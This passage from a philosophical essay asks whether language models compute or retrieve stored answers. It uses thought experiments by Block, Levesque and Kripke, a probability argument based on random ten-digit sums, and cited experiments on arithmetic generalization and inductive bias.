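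Millière and Buckner suggest treating Block's machine as a null hypothesis, the default explanation that evidence has to refute. Similarly, psychologists who study animals rule out reflexes and simple conditioning before they credit an animal with reasoning. The default is worth taking seriously because neural networks have memorized randomly assigned labels for millions of items, where there was no rule to learn.

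In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) argues that programmers would not have to invent the table's conversations, because an automatic process could compute an intelligent program's response to every input in advance. The table would then be an optimized version of that program, and McDermott argues that we should credit it with whatever mental states we credit to the program.

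The entries in a lookup table have to come from somewhere. In Block's story they come from the programmers, and in McDermott's they come from another program. A language model would have to get them from its training data. Its storage would limit how many answers it could hold, and even with unlimited storage, it could not look up an answer that its training data didn't contain.

### What "unbounded" can mean

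No language model's generalization is literally unbounded. A model accepts a limited number of tokens at a time from a limited vocabulary, so the number of possible prompts is finite. People have limits too. Block points out that nobody could pass a conversational test that lasted five hundred years.

Linguists have had a similar dispute about whether English has infinitely many sentences. The usual argument is that "very nice" is grammatical, and adding another "very" always produces another grammatical phrase, so there are infinitely many. Pullum (2012), in *Applying Logic to the Study of Human Language Syntax*, replies that this argument is circular. By the same reasoning, people could live to any age, because one year is a possible age and we can always add another year. Langendoen (2010), in *Just How Big Are Natural Languages*, reports that Pullum and Barbara Scholz examined several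 arguments for the infinity of language and found that none of them establishes it. Langendoen has also argued that languages are infinite.

Pullum thinks creativity doesn't depend on whether the number of possible sentences is infinite, and gives chess, bridge and haiku as examples. There are about 5 × 10^28 ways to deal the cards in bridge, a finite number but far too many for a player to memorize what to do with each. Similarly, the argument about language models requires only that there be far more possible inputs than a model could store or find in its training data.

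This also repairs a proof in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026). Choi imagines a rulebook that lets someone who knows no Chinese answer questions in Chinese, including questions about arithmetic. There are infinitely many such questions and the book is finite, so it must contain an algorithm rather than a table of answers. Pullum could object that nobody will live long enough to ask most of these questions. But the proof only requires that the questions people can ask outnumber the entries a book can hold.

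Choi measures the difference between the two kinds of rulebook with the ratio

I(S) = log N(S) / C(S)

Here N(S) is the number of independent outputs a system S can produce, and C(S) is the length of its full description, including any stored data. Outputs are independent if knowing one does not help predict another. A table has to grow with the number of its outputs, so its ratio shrinks toward zero. An algorithm of fixed length can produce more and more outputs as the inputs get longer, so its ratio keeps rising. Choi describes the table as memorizing and the algorithm as knowing.

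Counting only how many inputs a program can handle would be misleading. Block describes Joseph Weizenbaum's 200-line program that imitated a psychiatrist and could answer a sentence containing the word "father" with "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" That reply suits a practically endless range of sentences, yet the mechanism that produces it is of almost no interest. A large number of correct answers is good evidence of structure only if the answers differ and depend on the details of the question. Arithmetic is therefore a better test than conversation, where a vague reply is often good enough.

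### Adding two ten-digit numbers

Levesque (2009), in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, imagines a person who can't add, sitting in a room. People outside pass in lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and a book tells the person how to respond. One such book has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on for twenty levels. The person uses the first number to find the chapter, the second to find the section, and eventually reaches the sum. This book is a lookup table with 10^200 entries, so it can't exist.

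The other book is the length of a pamphlet and contains a table of the 100 sums of two single digits, with instructions for carrying and for moving from column to column. Levesque argues that someone who memorizes the pamphlet has learned to add, whether or not they realize it. The pamphlet also relies on a lookup table, but someone following it reuses the same 100 entries to answer 10^200 questions. So finding some lookup inside a model would not show that the model fails to compute.

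Two numbers are enough to make a table impossible for a language model. If we allow leading zeros, there are 10^20 pairs of ten-digit numbers. Suppose we draw 1,000 pairs at random and a model without tools adds all of them correctly. If its true error rate is e, the chance of a perfect score is

(1 − e)^1000

This falls to 5 percent when e is about 0.3 percent. We can therefore be 95 percent confident that the model would get more than 99.7 percent of all 10^20 sums right, even though nobody could check more than a tiny fraction of them. The questions have to be chosen at random, because a person choosing them might favor round numbers or sums that appear in textbooks.

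The table of answers would need about 3.5 × 10^21 bits, at about 35 bits per answer. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters. Even at 16 bits each, they hold about 2.6 × 10^13 bits, roughly 140 million times too few. A partial table would not help. If each parameter stored one complete sum, the chance that the table contained a random question would be about one in 60 million, and the chance that it contained all 1,000 would be about one in 10^7,796.

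The training data is also too small to be likely to contain any of our 1,000 questions. Even if each of the 33 trillion tokens in that model's pretraining were a different ten-digit sum, the expected number of our questions among them would be only 0.0003.

The model could store the addition table in compressed form, but only because the entries follow a rule. A program that can recover any entry from the two numbers is performing addition.

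This reasoning also applies when a model's score is imperfect. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) gave ten open models pairs of numbers and a written rule for adding them digit by digit. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right with five-digit numbers and 39 of 100 with 35-digit numbers. The lower score is much better evidence that the model was not looking up answers in a table. A table of the sums of all pairs of five-digit numbers would take about 18 gigabytes, which would fit in the 64 gigabytes that the model's parameters occupy at 16 bits each. There are about 10^70 pairs of 35-digit numbers, so a table that fit in the same space could supply practically none of the 39 correct answers.

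### Blending nearby answers

These calculations rule out exact lookup, but defenders of approximate retrieval think a model adapts stored items that resemble the question. Suppose a model stores 1.6 trillion sums, spread evenly over all possible pairs. Neighboring entries would differ by about 7,900 in one of the two numbers. If the model returned the answer to the nearest stored sum, it would typically be off by a few thousand in a total of about ten billion. It would usually get about the first six digits right, but it would get the whole answer right only about once in 7,900 attempts.

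Such small errors don't matter in many tasks. If a new film review closely resembles several favorable ones, it is probably favorable too. A model could classify 1,000 new reviews correctly by blending the labels of similar reviews, even though there are far more possible reviews than ten-digit sums. A perfect score on new reviews would therefore rule out exact lookup but not approximate retrieval.

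Addition is unusual because a sufficiently precise blend would be correct. If a new pair of numbers lies exactly halfway between two stored pairs, its sum lies exactly halfway between theirs. But the model would have to find weights accurate to ten digits and apply them without error, which is harder than adding the numbers. For remainders, even a precise blend can be wrong. In the earlier example, the straight-line blend of two known remainders gave 17 leftover rolls instead of 29.

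The novelty premise therefore has to concern answers as well as questions. For this argument, an input is close to the training data only if copying or blending the answers to nearby examples would give the right answer. Most ten-digit sums are not close in that sense, although the training data contains many addition problems. No sum would be new if novelty were judged by wording or semantic duplication, because a ten-digit sum is worded like millions of others and any exercise on the general method of addition counts as its semantic duplicate.

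### What each kind of novelty excludes

A success on a new question counts against some explanations but not others, depending on what is new about it.

| What is new | What success excludes | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Copying a stored answer |
| Wording | Matching the exact text of the question | Finding a stored answer by its meaning |
| Values | Storing every answer, and also blending if small changes to the question make nearby answers wrong | Running a stored procedure |
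| Combination of known parts | Storing one procedure for the whole problem | Joining several stored procedures |
| Method | Having a suitable procedure already stored | Building a procedure from smaller known steps |
| Concept | Using only concepts in the training data | Forming the concept out of older ones |

Exact answers to many random questions with new values are enough to show that a model computes. A procedure for addition is internal structure even if the model learned it from a textbook. To show that a model can connect procedures, we need questions that combine them in new ways, and to show that it can invent one, we need questions that require a new method. A model may add perfectly without ever having invented anything, so failing to find a new method doesn't show that it merely looks up sums.

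Yetman's two main examples against the lookup view rule out different things. Othello-GPT's success rules out a store of whole games. GPT-3's success with rotated colors rules out a store of color codes, but the model could still be blending.

The stronger conclusions are also harder to test. Researchers can draw 1,000 random sums, but they can't randomly sample problems that require a new method. They have to rely on a few cases, chosen by people or publicized because they succeeded, and on experts' judgments of what was new. Random sampling can therefore support confident conclusions mainly about new values and, in artificial settings, about new combinations.

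### Whether approximate retrieval already needs representations

Yetman has a different reply to the retrieval view. A program that translates English words into French using only a list can translate "cat" as "chat" and "kitten" as "chaton", but it can't translate "kitty" if that word isn't listed. If the program also sorts words by their pairs of adjacent letters, it can match "kitty" to "kitten", which shares three of its four pairs (ki, it and tt), and translate it as "chaton". This is approximate retrieval, and it handles a word that was not on the list.

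Yetman argues that this program is no longer just looking things up, because it compares the new word with stored features, which are plausibly learned representations. On this view, approximate retrieval in language models is one way of using representations rather than an alternative to them.

Yetman's definition of a representation is fairly demanding. An internal state R represents a feature z if R carries information about z, the system can use that information, using it makes robust behavior related to z possible, and R plays a causal part in that behavior. The information that R carries is

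I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R)

where H(z) is our uncertainty about the feature and H(z | R) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the state. An exact table can't produce robust behavior, because one changed letter defeats it. The letter-pair program copes with some changes, so it has a better claim to have representations.

The reply works against the claim that models only look things up in a table, but it also makes the conclusion less impressive. The program translates "kitchen" as "chaton", as it does "kitten", because "kitchen" shares ki, it and en with "kitten" and nothing with "cat". So the program represents how words are spelled rather than what they mean. If features like these count as internal structure, Kambhampati could accept that language models have it and keep nearly everything else in his view. Yetman deliberately takes no position on what language models represent or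 whether they understand anything.

How much the reply proves depends on the task. A program could sort film reviews fairly well by looking for a few words of praise or complaint. To sort ten-digit sums by their answers, it would need about 20 billion groups, one for each possible total, and it would have to add each new pair of numbers to know which group they belonged in. The same was true of winding the number line around a circle to find remainders. When answers have to be exact, finding the right features is nearly the whole task, so retrieval explains little of how the program gets them.

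### Different rules that fit the same answers

Even a perfect score on random sums doesn't tell us which rule the model follows. Barman and colleagues take up a puzzle that the philosopher Saul Kripke drew from Ludwig Wittgenstein in 1982. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 plus 57. You answer 125. But every sum you have ever done also fits another operation, which Kripke called quus:

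x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

A person's past sums don't determine whether they meant "plus" or "quus", a rule that gives the same answers as addition for those sums but different answers for some others. Barman and colleagues conclude that success on a finite test, even one with out-of-distribution items, can't establish that a model has acquired the general rule.

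A more realistic example is a model that adds correctly except when a carry has to pass through five columns in a row that each add up to 9. It would get 123,456 + 876,545 = 1,000,001 wrong, because the carry from the last column has to pass through the other five. Only about one in 44,000 random pairs of ten-digit numbers requires such a carry. The model would therefore have about a 98 percent chance of a perfect score on our 1,000 questions, but it would fail every question designed to expose the fault.

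A pattern can hold in a hundred trillion cases without being a general rule, as in an example Pullum mentions from mathematics. A standard formula estimates how many prime numbers there are up to a given number. A computer search found no number below 10^14 for which the estimate is too low, yet mathematicians have proved that it is too low for infinitely many larger numbers.

Kripke's puzzle weakens the argument less than it might seem to. It applies equally to people, who have also done only finitely many sums. And a model that follows addition up to 20 digits and something else after that still has to compute the ten-digit sums. The model's size also limits which strange rules it could follow. It can't store a long list of arbitrary exceptions among 10^20 sums, so its exceptions must follow some fairly simple pattern, as the lost carries do. We still can't infer how the model will behave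 on inputs of a kind we didn't test.

Choi discusses a system that computes correctly within a limit. An adder circuit with a fixed width adds any two numbers that fit, but handling numbers twice as long takes about twice as much hardware. By Choi's definition, it computes sums without knowing addition. Some language models seem to behave this way. Barman and colleagues report that models added numbers nearly perfectly up to the longest length in their training data, but their accuracy collapsed beyond it. Six remedies from earlier research often raised the limit but did not remove it.

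Their results with the written rule are less clear. They say a system that follows a rule may decline gradually on longer inputs, because of limited memory or precision, but should not suddenly collapse. If Qwen3-32B had the same small chance of a slip at every digit, its score of 90 percent with five-digit numbers would imply 0.9^7, or 48 percent, with 35-digit numbers. It scored 39 percent, so accumulated slips may explain most of the decline. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82 percent to 0, while the same calculation gives 25 percent, so its decline looks more like a failure to continue the rule.

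The models were also told to write out every step, but only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit sums came with the right steps. The model may often have used some other method of addition that it had already learned. This weakens the evidence that it followed the instructions, but not the evidence that it computed the sum.

In another test, Barman and colleagues had models turn a word problem into a formula and then apply their own formula to a new story with different numbers. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B scored 92 and 90 percent when they solved the new problems directly, but 87 and 72 percent when they had to use their formulas. With a wider range of numbers, the formula scores fell to 44 and 30 percent. Qwen3-32B had written the correct formula for 191 of the 214 original problems. It applied 181 of these correctly with the narrower range, but only 90 with the wider one. A model that knows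 a formula evidently can't always apply it reliably, and two models with nearly equal test scores can differ considerably in how well they write formulas and how well they apply them.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, show that even a perfect fit to the training distribution may not determine how a model behaves on prompts outside it. They trained a transformer on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aaabbb. These strings obey two rules: the numbers of a's and b's are equal, and no a comes after a b. A prompt such as "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in training. We can still ask whether the model will add two b's to satisfy the first rule.

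Nothing in the usual measure of fit rewards this. If p is the training distribution and q is the model's, the measure is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x) / q(x))

A string with p(x) = 0 adds nothing to the total, so the model can continue it in any way without affecting its score. Yet the transformer kept the numbers equal in 43.7 percent of such cases. Reizinger and colleagues attribute this to inductive bias, the tendency of a model's design and training method to favor some rules over others. They trained two more models with extra examples, one to encourage the first rule and the other to discourage it. All three models had the same minimal error on ordinary test strings but differed widely on the unfamiliar prompts.

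The same problem arises when unfamiliar prompts are merely very rare. Reizinger and colleagues prove, for one kind of artificial language, that a model can match the training distribution as closely as we like and still be unable to learn from examples in a long enough prompt. Such prompts are so improbable that failing on them barely affects how closely the model matches the distribution.

To find out which rule a model follows, researchers can test it on inputs for which the possible rules give different answers, such as sums with long carries. They can also examine the model's internal activations, as they did with Othello-GPT.
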